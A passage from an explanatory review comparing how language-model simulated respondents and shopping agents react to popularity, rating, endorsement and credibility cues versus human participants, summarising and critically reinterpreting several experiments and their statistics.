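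Like attribute importance, the threshold doesn't measure how far a panel's answers move. If peer support rises from 30% to 90%, the chance of preferring the policy to the status quo rises from 43% to 57% for the first respondent and from 35% to 65% for the respondent in the last row. The second change is about twice as large, even though the two respondents have the same threshold.

### Five models on energy policies

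In the energy task, Hitz and colleagues found that peer support had an importance of 13.0% for people and a much higher importance for four of the five models. Importance can't exceed 100%, which compresses large differences. The last column of the table therefore gives the ratio of peer support to the five other attributes combined, scaled so that the human ratio (13 to 87) equals 1.

| Respondents | Importance of peer support | Weight relative to all other attributes, people = 1 |
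|---|---|---|
| People | 13.0% | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.1% | 7.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 32.4% | 3.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.5% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.1% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.8% | 0.9 |

For GPT-3.5, peer opinion mattered slightly more than all the policy's other attributes combined, including cost and minimum distance from homes. A change in peer support that would barely affect most human participants could determine a simulated participant's choice.

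Lower noise is a poor explanation for these gaps because it doesn't change attribute importance. Estimation error does change it, but with six attributes, error would push each importance towards about a sixth, or 17%. People were below that and four of the models were well above it, so error is more likely to have hidden part of the difference than to have created it.

Newer models were not consistently closer to people. GPT-3.5, the oldest, was the worst, but the three models from 2025 ranged from 11.8% to 29.5%, and GPT-5 mini, the only one of the three close to people, came out before Claude Haiku 4.5.

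GPT-5 mini also had a lower adoption threshold than people, even though it gave slightly less weight to peers. This seems contradictory, but the two measures divide by different things. If peer support runs from nobody to everybody, its range is simply *γ*, and multiplying the measures gives

threshold × importance = gap ÷ summed ranges of all attributes

Both terms on the left were lower for GPT-5 mini than for people, so the gap must also have been smaller relative to how much the attributes matter overall. This means GPT-5 mini's simulated respondents were closer to supporting a policy before they learned anything about their peers, like the respondent in the third row of the earlier table. With invented thresholds of 60% for people and 40% for the model, for example, the gap would be 7.8% of the total for people and 4.7% for the model.

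That error would matter to a government that wanted to know how many people back a policy, but it isn't over-responsiveness to popularity. For the other four models, a large weight on peers would lower the threshold by itself, and a smaller gap may have lowered it further. A comparison based only on thresholds would have put all five models in the same category.

### The app task and other prompts

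The simulated respondents were also generally quicker than people to adopt messaging apps. When Hitz and colleagues put the estimated thresholds into simulated social networks, adoption spread faster and further in both tasks. They report how the app attributes ranked in importance but not the percentages, so the app task provides much less evidence about the size of the excess weight.

Those percentages would be useful. People's choices of app depended on their friends much more often than their choices of policy did, so a model that weights popularity heavily in every task might be nearly right about apps and badly wrong about policies. A company could perhaps correct the model with a single factor if its weight on peers were several times the human weight in both tasks, but would need a different correction for each task if the model gave peers the same heavy weight in both.

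A model's answers may also depend on how the prompt is worded. A phrase that makes adoption sound like the expected answer could shrink the gap and so lower the threshold without changing the weight on peers. Hitz and colleagues tried four variants of the prompt, but only on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Those were sensible choices, since one had matched people's weight on peers and the other had more than doubled the importance of peers. The figures for GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 depend on a single prompt.

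### Like counts on news articles

A like count is a weaker reason to act than a friend's choice of messaging app, because the likes come from strangers and don't make an article more useful to the reader. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) included likes in one of its 19 preregistered studies, which compared people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset with their digital twins. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with its human counterpart's answers from that dataset, about 128,000 characters of text.

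In this study, 300 people and their 300 twins each rated 18 articles from 1 (very unlikely to share) to 7 (very likely to share). Each article had one of four headlines based on real but odd news stories. Two had proved more entertaining in an earlier test, including one about two elderly men who sneaked out of a nursing home to attend a heavy metal festival. The other two included one about the search for a stolen gold toilet. The articles also varied in source (BBC News, PBS News, Reddit or Quora), number of likes (20, 200 or 2,000), and whether they were described as entertaining or informative and as conservative or liberal.

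Peng and colleagues estimated part-worths separately for every person and every twin, in points on the rating scale. They then took the range of each attribute's part-worths for each respondent and averaged the ranges.

| Attribute | Average range, people | Average range, twins |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| Source | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Number of likes | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Political lean | 0.33 | 0.70 |
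| Content type | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Measured as a share of the summed ranges, the importance of likes was about 11% for people and 27% for twins. Hitz and colleagues found similar figures for people and for several of their models, though the similarity is probably partly luck, because importance depends heavily on the other attributes in an experiment. The headline influenced the twins less than it influenced people, so the twins weren't just reacting more strongly to everything.

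The ranges understate the difference. Each person's regression estimated 11 numbers from 18 ratings, so random error inflates the ranges. A person who prefers obscure articles also raises the average range, even though she lowers the average effect of likes.

The average part-worths avoid both problems. When the number of likes rose from 20 to 2,000, average ratings on a seven-point scale rose by 0.12 points for people and 0.98 for the twins, a difference of about 0.85 points. The twins' ratings rose roughly half a point with each tenfold increase in likes. The part-worth was higher for 2,000 likes than for 20 among 99% of twins and about 46% of people.

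Giving likes this much excess weight can reverse a prediction. According to the average part-worths, people would rather share a more entertaining headline with 20 likes than a less entertaining one with 2,000, by about 0.6 points, while the twins prefer the less entertaining one by about 0.4 points. An editor who asked the twins which of the two stories to promote would get the wrong answer.

Asking the twins what mattered to them would not have revealed the problem. After rating the articles, both people and twins scored the importance of each attribute from 1 to 7. The twins gave likes an average of 2.19, their lowest score for any attribute, compared with 2.50 from people. The twins also rated likes as a worse guide to an article's accuracy than people did (1.27 against 2.33). They described themselves as readers who care about reliable sources and ignore popularity, but their article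 ratings did not fit that description.

### Trusted and untrusted sources

Whether the twins over-responded to the source is less clear. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins, unlike people, distinguished between trusted and untrusted sources. Their evidence is that the BBC and PBS had higher part-worths than Reddit and Quora for 69% of twins and 46% of people. The human figure wasn't significantly different from half.

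However, the average effects were almost identical. A trusted source raised people's ratings by 0.19 points and the twins' ratings by 0.20. Shares and averages can differ like this when some people react strongly and many hardly react. The headlines showed the same pattern. Entertainment had a larger average effect on people than on twins (0.74 points against 0.60), but a smaller majority of people preferred the entertaining headlines.

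The twins gave the source about the right weight on average, but they varied much too little from one another. A publisher could use them to get a good estimate of how much a BBC label raises average willingness to share, but would overestimate the proportion of people who prefer a BBC story to a Reddit story by 23 points.

Respondents in the study also had little reason to care about trust. All the headlines were light and came from reputable news organizations, and a person can share a story about a gold toilet without checking where it was published. If the article were about a vaccine, people might distinguish more between the BBC and Reddit, and the twins might too. The close match on the average effect may therefore not hold for serious news.

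### How much rests on one experiment

Other research supports the finding that like counts have little effect on people in surveys. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) describes an experiment in which people rated news headlines with no engagement figures or with low, medium or high ones. In about 21,000 ratings, the level of engagement had no significant effect on how accurate a headline seemed or how willing people were to share it. The effects Zoizner and colleagues found were also small. If the human effect is usually this small, even a modest effect of likes on a model's answers could be an over-response.

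Matched evidence on how models respond to like counts is thin. It comes mainly from the study by Peng and colleagues, which used one model, four headlines and three like counts. Across their 19 studies, they also tried other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that GPT-4.1 gave the best results overall. But an overall score doesn't show how each model responds to likes, and models can differ greatly on a single cue, as they did in the energy task.

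Both comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier. The direction of their results is a good reason to test a newer model for over-responsiveness, but GPT-5 mini's result suggests that a newer model may not show it.

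## Like counts in simulated feeds, and ratings and best-seller labels in shopping tasks

In the experiments on policies, apps and news articles, researchers set how popular each option appeared. On social media, popularity comes from the users, because each like adds to the count that the next person sees. Some simulations reproduce this process by having language models use an artificial platform. Other experiments give models shopping tasks, where the cues are star ratings, review counts and best-seller labels. Researchers have found large effects in both kinds of experiment, but only some of the experiments include a comparison with people.

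### A simulated Weibo feed

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, built a small imitation of Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. (The digital-twin study of news articles is by a different Peng.) The simulation's 558 users all ran on the small model Qwen-8B. Their profiles and follower links came from real Weibo users who had discussed the AI company DeepSeek, and the feed began with 50 real posts about the company.

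The simulation covered one day in three-minute steps, with about five users active in each step. Each active user saw a selection of posts with their current like and reshare counts. The user could read a post, like it, repost it or quote it with a comment. Every action except reading raised the counts that later users saw.

Across 12 conditions, the researchers varied how many posts a user saw at once, from about 7 to about 33. They also varied the prompt, which either included no information about normal behaviour, or stated that people mostly like posts or that they mostly repost them. Users read without engaging 73% to 98% of the time, depending on the condition, but they were far more likely to engage with posts that were already popular (odds ratio of about 102).

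### What an odds ratio of 102 means

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 102 doesn't mean that engagement was 102 times as likely. In the condition that produced this ratio, with 7 posts and no statement about normal behaviour, the regression gives a post with a popularity score of zero a 5.8% chance of engagement, or odds of 0.062. One more unit of popularity multiplies the odds by 102, to about 6.3, or a probability of 86%.

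That is still a very large effect, but how large depends on the size of a unit. The popularity score is the logarithm of a post's combined likes and reshares, and Peng and colleagues don't specify the base. Doubling engagement would multiply the odds by about 25 if the logarithm is natural, where one unit is a 2.7-fold increase in engagement, but by only about 4 if it is base 10, where one unit is a tenfold increase.

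The ratio also depends on the condition. When users saw 33 posts, adding up the relevant regression terms gives a ratio of 19 if the prompt described liking as normal and nearly 3,000 if it described reposting as normal. The figure of 102 therefore isn't a general measure of how strongly Qwen-8B responds to likes.

### Why growing counts are weaker evidence

Suppose one of the 50 posts is unusually funny. Early and later users would both like it for that reason, so posts with many likes would go on to receive more even if nobody could see the counts. This problem may be worse in the simulation than on the real Weibo, because one model runs all 558 users and their tastes are probably similar.

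The regression can't separate the appeal of a post from the effect of its like count, because its terms cover popularity, the number of posts, the statement about normal behaviour and combinations of these, but not the post's content. Fakey, the news game with human players, avoided this problem by drawing each article's count at random. A simulated feed could do the same, or it could let the counts grow and hide them from half of the users.

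The study also had no human participants, and Peng and colleagues present their results as patterns to test on people. That seems right, because an odds ratio of 102 can't establish over-responsiveness without a human odds ratio for comparison. The human ratio on a real feed might also be large, since good posts collect likes there too.

The software behind the feed comes from an earlier project that did compare simulated users with people. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) followed the design of a 2013 field experiment in which researchers controlled the first vote on online comments. In a simulated Reddit, some comments began with one like, some with one dislike and some with neither. Comments that began with a like ended up with scores close to those in the human experiment. When comments began with a dislike, the simulated users tended to add more dislikes, whereas people were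 more likely to respond with likes. Llama-3-8B, the model in this test, therefore over-responded to a sign of unpopularity but not to a sign of popularity.

### Music charts with and without visible counts

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people could listen to unfamiliar songs and download them. They let the popularity counts grow, and also ran a version without counts. They tested 13 models, each simulating 12,960 listeners using persona prompts with demographic details and favourite genres.

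Each listener saw the titles of 48 computer-generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For every model, one group of 1,440 listeners saw no recommendation counts. Eight separate groups of 720 saw the counts next to titles in random order, and another eight saw the titles sorted by popularity. The random-order groups differed from the first group only in seeing the counts, so if their recommendations shifted towards a few songs, the counts must have caused the shift, not the songs' own appeal.

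To measure the shift, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

divergence = Σ *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* is a song's share of recommendations when counts are visible, and *q* is its share when they are not. Averaged over the models, the divergence was about nine times the human level when titles were in random order and about four times the human level when they were sorted by popularity.

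These ratios exaggerate how much more an individual simulated listener reacts. For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in shares, so a ninefold divergence corresponds to a shift about three times as large. Recommendations for a song with a lucky start also attract more recommendations, so a modest difference in individual reactions can grow into a large difference between charts.

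The models again varied greatly. With titles sorted by popularity, GPT-5 was close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged from it more than eight times as far. Models that scored higher on a general index of ability tended to diverge less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 for sorted titles and −0.55 for titles in random order.

The human figures come from the original experiment, whose participants heard the songs and downloaded the ones they wanted, so Hashemi and colleagues call their comparison qualitative. The difference could matter a lot, because someone who has heard a song has more reason to disagree with the crowd than someone who has only read the lyrics. Still, the comparison is better evidence than the Weibo feed that models respond too strongly to popularity, and it fits the energy task, where most models gave popularity too much weight and one didn't.

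### ABxLab: two products and a message

Online shops use many of the same cues. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed ABxLab, a program that alters web pages before an AI agent reads them. An AI agent is a model that can take actions such as clicking and scrolling. The agent's task was to look at two products in a copy of an online shop and add the better one to the cart.

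The researchers tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products. The products in a pair belonged to the same category, and their ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100. The higher price was at most 50% above the lower one. In two-thirds of the trials, one of the products had a short message under its title. There were ten messages:

| Type | Messages |
|---|---|
| Expert endorsement | Highly recommended by experts in the field; top pick of the review site Wirecutter |
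| Popularity | Best seller; bought by more than 50,000 customers |
| Scarcity | Available only for the next hour; limited edition |
| Drawback | A newer version exists; no returns |
| Offer | Free shipping; buy one, get one free |

Each message appeared once on each product in every pair. Including the trials with no message, each model completed 1,500 trials. Thirty people recruited online completed the same 1,500 trials, 50 each.

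The table below gives the effects in percentage points. The last column comes from a second version of the experiment, in which both products had the same rating and price. For the two drawbacks, the researchers counted choosing the other product as following the message.

| Respondents | Higher rating | Message | Message, with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
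| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | 23.9 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61.0 | 18.7 | 38.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| **People** | **5.0** | **9.9** | **not tested** |
| GPT-5 Mini | 73.8 | 8.8 | 25.2 |
| o4 Mini | 81.2 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.6 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
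| o3 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 36.6 | 3.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.8 | 0.7 | −5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 20.6 | −4.0 | 11.8 |

### Ratings

A higher rating made 14 of the 17 models 34 to 81 points more likely to choose a product. The effect on people was 5 points, which wasn't significantly different from zero.

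That human figure is imprecise because it comes from only 30 people. A lower price made them 9.4 points more likely to choose a product, and even that effect wasn't statistically significant, so the true effect of a higher rating on people could easily be 10 or 15 points. That would still be far below its effect on the 14 models.

Some of the gap probably comes from noise. Thirteen models also reacted significantly to price, by 15 to 34 points, so most of the models were more responsive than people to both of the main facts on the page. People may also choose headphones for their looks, but the agents saw only the page's text.

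A rating describes how satisfied the buyers were, not how many there were, so it isn't quite a popularity cue either. For example, one pair of headphones in the experiment had a rating of 70% from just two reviews.

### Messages

The results for messages are much more mixed, with eight models responding more strongly than people and nine less strongly. The median effect among the models was 8.8 points, slightly below the human effect of 9.9. These results don't support Cherep and colleagues' claim that the agents' biases exceed those of people on every dimension they measured.

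Their overall comparison averages the sizes of the effects of viewing order, rating, price and message. People average about 7 points, and every model averages at least 13. GPT-4.1 Nano averages about 23, almost entirely because it usually chose whichever product it had viewed first. The messages didn't affect its choices, so its high average doesn't mean that a best-seller label would sway it.

The largest message effects, up to 62 points, come from the version with equal ratings and prices. For o3, the effect rose from 8 points to 48 in this version. It seems to have relied on the ratings when they differed and used the message to break ties. No people took part in this version, and they might also go with Wirecutter's choice when they can't otherwise tell two products apart, so comparing the 62 points with the human effect of 9.9 points would be misleading.

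All of these figures pool the ten messages, only four of which are popularity or trust cues. Others, such as free shipping, offer shoppers a real benefit. The Wirecutter message had the largest effect on the models, followed by "buy one, get one free" and then the best-seller label. Wirecutter also seems to account for most of the human effect. But each message appeared in only 100 human decisions, so each share can be estimated only to within about 10 percentage points either way. The experiment therefore can't precisely measure how much more a best-seller label sways a given model than it sways people.

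### Endorsements and reviews on a full page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built ACES, a mock shop that shows AI agents eight products at a time. For each of eight categories, including toothpaste and washing machines, they created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. The agents saw each page as a screenshot.

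The researchers then fitted a logit model like the one used in conjoint experiments. In this model, a label multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by the exponential of the label's coefficient. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label had a coefficient of 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9 and raises a 10% chance of being chosen to 24%. The table shows how each change affects a product that starts with a 10% chance. The row on reviews is calculated from the published coefficients.

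| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The "Overall Pick" label, which is the shop's own endorsement, had a much larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash than on the other two models. With the label, a seller could raise the price by 138% and Gemini would choose the product just as often, compared with 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 65% for GPT-4.1. Doubling the number of reviews, the purest popularity cue in the experiment, would offset a price increase of 17–37%. Like willingness to pay, these figures don't depend on how noisy a model's choices are overall.

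The same models could also miss a cue. In a separate test, one of eight otherwise identical listings had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest. GPT-4o chose a different listing 72% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 29% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose the highest-rated one. When asked why they had failed, the models sometimes treated all the listings as identical.

ACES had no human participants, as Allouah and colleagues acknowledge. The effects go in the directions one would expect from people, who also like good reviews and low prices. But the three models' responses differ so much in size that they can't all match people's. The study doesn't show which model comes closest, or whether any of them overreacts.

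### What a best-seller line is worth

When two products are otherwise identical, an agent may choose the one with a message almost every time, even if it gives the message little weight. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) instead measure the message's value by how much they must raise the price of the product with the message before the agent chooses it only half the time.

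In all 144 trials at equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones described as a best-selling model with over 10,000 customers. It also nearly always chose a product with an extra neutral, factual sentence, but that sentence was worth only 2% of the price, compared with 12.9% for the best-seller line. A message can therefore determine nearly every choice between equal products and still be worth very little, which is another reason for caution about the 62 points in ABxLab.

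Wording mattered as much as the kind of cue. For GPT-4o, "A popular choice" was worth 0.7% of the price, a claim of over 1,000 customers was worth 1.3%, and the strongest version, a number one best seller with over 100,000 customers, was worth 21.4%. A recommendation by audio experts was worth 19.8% on headphones but 1.9% on a coffee machine, so GPT-4o wasn't reacting only to the word "experts".

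Claude Sonnet valued the best-seller line with 10,000 customers at 1.8% and the expert recommendation at 1.6%. These values are low partly because the model was very sensitive to price and quickly abandoned the more expensive of two equal products. But GPT-4o was about as sensitive to price, so the difference between the two models probably reflects how much weight they give the messages. Buecheler and colleagues had no human comparison in this task either.

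### Choosing for a user

None of these shopping agents was told to impersonate a shopper. In ABxLab, they were told to find the best product. In ACES, they were told to act as personal shopping assistants and choose what would suit a typical person, and in the study of best-seller lines they made a recommendation to a customer. A strong reaction to ratings may be good service in these roles, but it would be an error in a simulated respondent.

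The shopping results therefore can't show how much simulated shoppers over-respond. A rating's effect on GPT-5 was 57 points larger than its effect on people when GPT-5 was looking for the best product. That difference could be much smaller, or larger, if GPT-5 had to answer as a 46-year-old woman from Ohio.

One part of ABxLab does show how much a description of a person can change the result. Cherep and colleagues gave six models a short statement about the user they were shopping for. When the statement said the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the messages lost nearly all their effect, and the agents sometimes avoided the product with the message. When it said the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents chose that product almost every time and mostly ignored price and rating. Statements about a tight budget or a preference for highly rated products worked the same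 way.

Most people who value expert advice still look at the price. But it isn't clear that the agents overreacted, because no people did this version of the task, and an assistant who knows only one thing about a customer has more reason to act on it alone. Still, the result suggests a risk in writing persona prompts. If a persona includes a line such as "trusts her doctor", a doctor's endorsement might decide almost all of her simulated choices.

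Most persona prompts contain no such line, but many do mention income. A model might respond to a low income as it did to a tight budget in ABxLab, by choosing the cheapest option nearly every time. In ACES, an instruction to prioritize price reduced the value of the "Overall Pick" label. A panel with many low-income personas could therefore under-respond to labels and endorsements, even if the same model over-responds to them when it shops for a user it knows nothing about.

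## Expert labels, credibility labels and the opinions of peers

Wirecutter's endorsement swayed the shopping agents in ABxLab more than any other message. Other experiments vary who endorses an answer, whether a headline carries a credibility label, or what a respondent learns about other people's views.

### When nine experts are wrong

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a sentence about how others had answered, for example that nine domain experts had all answered "no". They attributed the answer to a unanimous group of one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models. The experiment therefore tested both a popularity cue, the group size, and a trust cue, the word "experts".

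Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 each answered 300 questions on reading comprehension, 300 on multi-step reasoning and 300 on moral judgement. The group's answer had an even chance of being right, whatever its label. Each prompt contained only one question, so the models could not infer this.

The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer without a group, and how often they followed a group of nine that was wrong.

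| Questions | No group (range across models) | Nine other models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Some of these errors would have happened anyway. On reading comprehension, nine mistaken models added about 5 errors per 100 questions, while nine mistaken experts added about 25. Nine mistaken friends had almost the same effect as nine models.

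The group's label affected agreement more than its size did. In Bajaj and Tiganj's regression, changing the label from "LLMs" to "experts" multiplied the odds of agreeing with the group by about 2.7. Increasing the group from one member to nine multiplied the odds by only 1.2 to 1.4, depending on the base of the logarithm in the regression. Nine is a small group, though, so the result might not extend to a post with thousands of likes.

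For Llama, they could also read the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no". On the reading questions, nine mistaken experts multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 2,900 on average, compared with 40 for nine models and 10 for nine friends. A shift that large can still leave the answer unchanged. If the initial odds were 10,000 to 1 in favour of the right answer, they would still be about 3.5 to 1 in its favour after the experts' answers were added.

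Most survey questions have no right answer that a model could be sure of. If a model starts out almost evenly split between two policies, a much smaller shift would determine which one it chooses. Expert labels could therefore influence simulated opinions more than they influenced answers to these factual questions, although the experiment didn't test such opinions.

In a second experiment, the models were given opposite answers by one human and one other language model. They changed the answer they had given without advice in only 4% to 13% of cases. When the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of these changes were towards the human's answer, depending on the type of question. When the human was a friend, only 28% to 40% were, so the models more often switched to the other model's answer.

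Bajaj and Tiganj had no human participants, and the models answered without a persona. A person who learned that nine experts disagreed with her might change her answer as often as the models did, and in many cases that would be sensible.

### Human experts and algorithms

A model's trust in experts can also depend on how researchers measure it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 in two ways. Each model first rated, from 1 to 100, how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music.

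All eight models rated the human expert higher on average, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (Llama 3 70B). Five significantly favoured the human on every task. In the earlier survey that supplied most of the tasks, people favoured the human on 77% of them.

Then Bo and colleagues gave the models track records for six of the tasks. Each prompt listed ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. One of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on one of them to get the next case right.

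Here most models favored the algorithm instead. For predictions of student performance, they bet on the algorithm 70% of the time, although it was the better predictor in only half of the trials. When the human had the better record, the smaller model in each family still bet on the algorithm about 68% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the larger one. The labels seem to cause this preference, because the models showed no consistent preference when both predictors were called algorithms.

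A panel's answer to "Whom do you trust?" is therefore a poor guide to which source will influence it. Similarly, the digital twins rated likes as unimportant but then favoured popular articles.

The results also changed quickly. When Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap in trust was close to zero. Only GPT-5's gap was statistically significant, and it favoured the algorithm. The newer models were also much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and their remaining lean towards algorithms was no longer significant.

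Human attitudes may also have changed. Bo and colleagues took all their human data from a survey published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. In a more recent experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy than the human advisers, who were not described as experts. A model that trusts algorithms more than people did in 2019 might therefore be close to people today. Donations didn't differ between the three groups, so stated trust was a poor guide to behaviour in people too.

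### Credibility labels on headlines

Hoq and Weninger gave each simulated respondent the persona of one of their 522 American participants. The personas included the participant's political affiliation and, where available, details such as age and education. The participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. For 244 of them, each headline came with a verdict from an AI system, such as "Inaccurate", "Unverified" or "Accurate", while the other 278 saw no verdict.

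The labels slightly raised people's average rating. The study measures the size of this effect with partial eta squared:

partial *η*² = variation due to the labels ÷ (variation due to the labels + unexplained variation)

For people, *η*² was about .003, so the presence of labels accounted for roughly 0.3% of the variation in ratings that other factors didn't explain. With two groups of about equal size, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations between them (2 × √[*η*² ÷ (1 − *η*²)]). The last column of the table shows how much higher respondents rated the accuracy of headlines that leaned towards their own political side than of those that leaned towards the other.

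| Respondents | Partial *η*² of labels | Approximate difference in standard deviations | Own side minus other side, in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .003 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | .002 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .001 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | .168 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Only Llama responded more strongly than people did. Its partial eta squared was 56 times the human figure, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because eta squared grows with the square of an effect. In standard deviations, Llama's response was about eight times as large as people's. The political slant of the headlines had a clear effect on people but none on Llama.

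Standard deviations can be misleading in this comparison. If a model's ratings vary less than people's, an effect of the same size in standard deviations is smaller in rating points.

People may also have responded to the labels even though the average effect was tiny. "Inaccurate" should lower a rating and "Accurate" should raise it, so the effects largely cancel out when a study compares all labelled headlines with all unlabelled ones. Hoq and Weninger therefore also calculated how much ratings changed for each of the 63 combinations of headline, label and political group. The correlation between simulated and human changes was 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. GPT-5.2's changes were also close to people's in size, while Gemma's were too small.

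Llama's errors look different in this second analysis. They included a constant bias, and its rating changes increased too little as the human changes increased. It may have raised its ratings whenever a label appeared and adjusted too little for which label it was. A publisher testing a warning label on such a panel could get a badly misleading result, perhaps even one in the wrong direction.

Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model, and few companies would choose it for a panel if they could afford a better one. GPT-5.2's result is more relevant to current products and is reassuring about this kind of label, but it comes from one experiment with one prompt wording.

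### A dermatologist's sunscreen

Product tests usually present a trust cue along with everything else about the product. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asked 94 Indian women about three invented sunscreens. One was developed by an Indian dermatologist, one drew on Ayurveda (a traditional Indian system of medicine), and one was a Korean prestige brand. The women rated how likely they were to buy each and explained why.

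Of 94 women, 39 picked the dermatologist's sunscreen, more than picked either of the others, but the dermatologist may not have been the reason. The three sunscreens also differed in ingredients, promised benefits and price (699 rupees for the dermatologist's, 499 for the Ayurvedic one and 1,299 for the Korean one). The test therefore can't isolate the effect of a medical authority on either people or models.

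Pandey and Jajoo's study is more informative about doubt. The researchers sorted the women's explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price and trust in the evidence, and recorded whether each counted for or against buying. They did the same with simulated explanations from Gemma 4 31B, which was given a persona and some general information about sunscreen habits. Gemma recovered 56% of the women's reasons for buying but only 23% of their objections. Combining its answers as a sceptic, a balanced respondent and an enthusiast raised these figures to 73% and 44%.

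Gemma often repeated the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin well enough, whereas a simulated explanation might list those ingredients as an advantage. Using Gemma's reasons to predict the women's purchase ratings gave less accurate results than using no reasons. On a five-point scale, a statistical model's average error was 0.63 points with the women's real reasons, 0.92 with no reasons and 1.14 with Gemma's.

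Language models also sorted the women's explanations, so some disagreements may be coding errors. But if simulated shoppers rarely express doubt, a line such as "tested by dermatologists" will tend to help a product in a simulation even when some real customers don't believe it. In this sample, 16 of the 94 women rated their trust in sunscreen makers' protection claims at 1 or 2 out of 5.

### Judging whether someone is trustworthy

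Descriptions of a person's character can work like trust cues. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) tested how far five models and 1,000 people would trust someone after reading a description of them. The five scenarios were rating a senior manager, setting the size of a loan, donating to someone's non-profit, choosing how many days to spend with a trip guide, and choosing how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's competence, kindness, honesty, age, sex and religion.

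In the manager scenario, a description of high competence raised the models' scores by an average of 3.6 points over a description of low competence, and people's scores by 1.6. The figures were 3.3 and 1.5 for kindness, and 3.2 and 1.3 for honesty. The models responded in the same direction as people but more than twice as strongly.

In some scenarios but not others, the models relied more than people did on how competent or honest someone seemed when deciding how far to trust them. The table gives the correlation between trust and these perceived traits.

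| Scenario | Competence, models | Competence, people | Honesty, models | Honesty, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.45–0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.73 |
| Trip guide | 0.40–0.61 | 0.47 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.45 |
| Babysitter | 0.60–0.86 | 0.48 | 0.66–0.86 | 0.43 |
| Loan | 0.36–0.61 | 0.18 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.11 |
| Donation | 0.19–0.37 | 0.02 | 0.09–0.36 | 0.02 |

People's trust in the manager followed his apparent competence and honesty about as closely as the models' did. For loans and donations, people's decisions hardly followed these traits, while the models' decisions followed them much more closely. People may care less about character when money is involved, but they also differ greatly in how much they can afford and how generous they are, which lowers the human correlations. The models had much less of this variation because Lerman and Dover ran each model repeatedly on the same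 descriptions instead of having it represent many different people.

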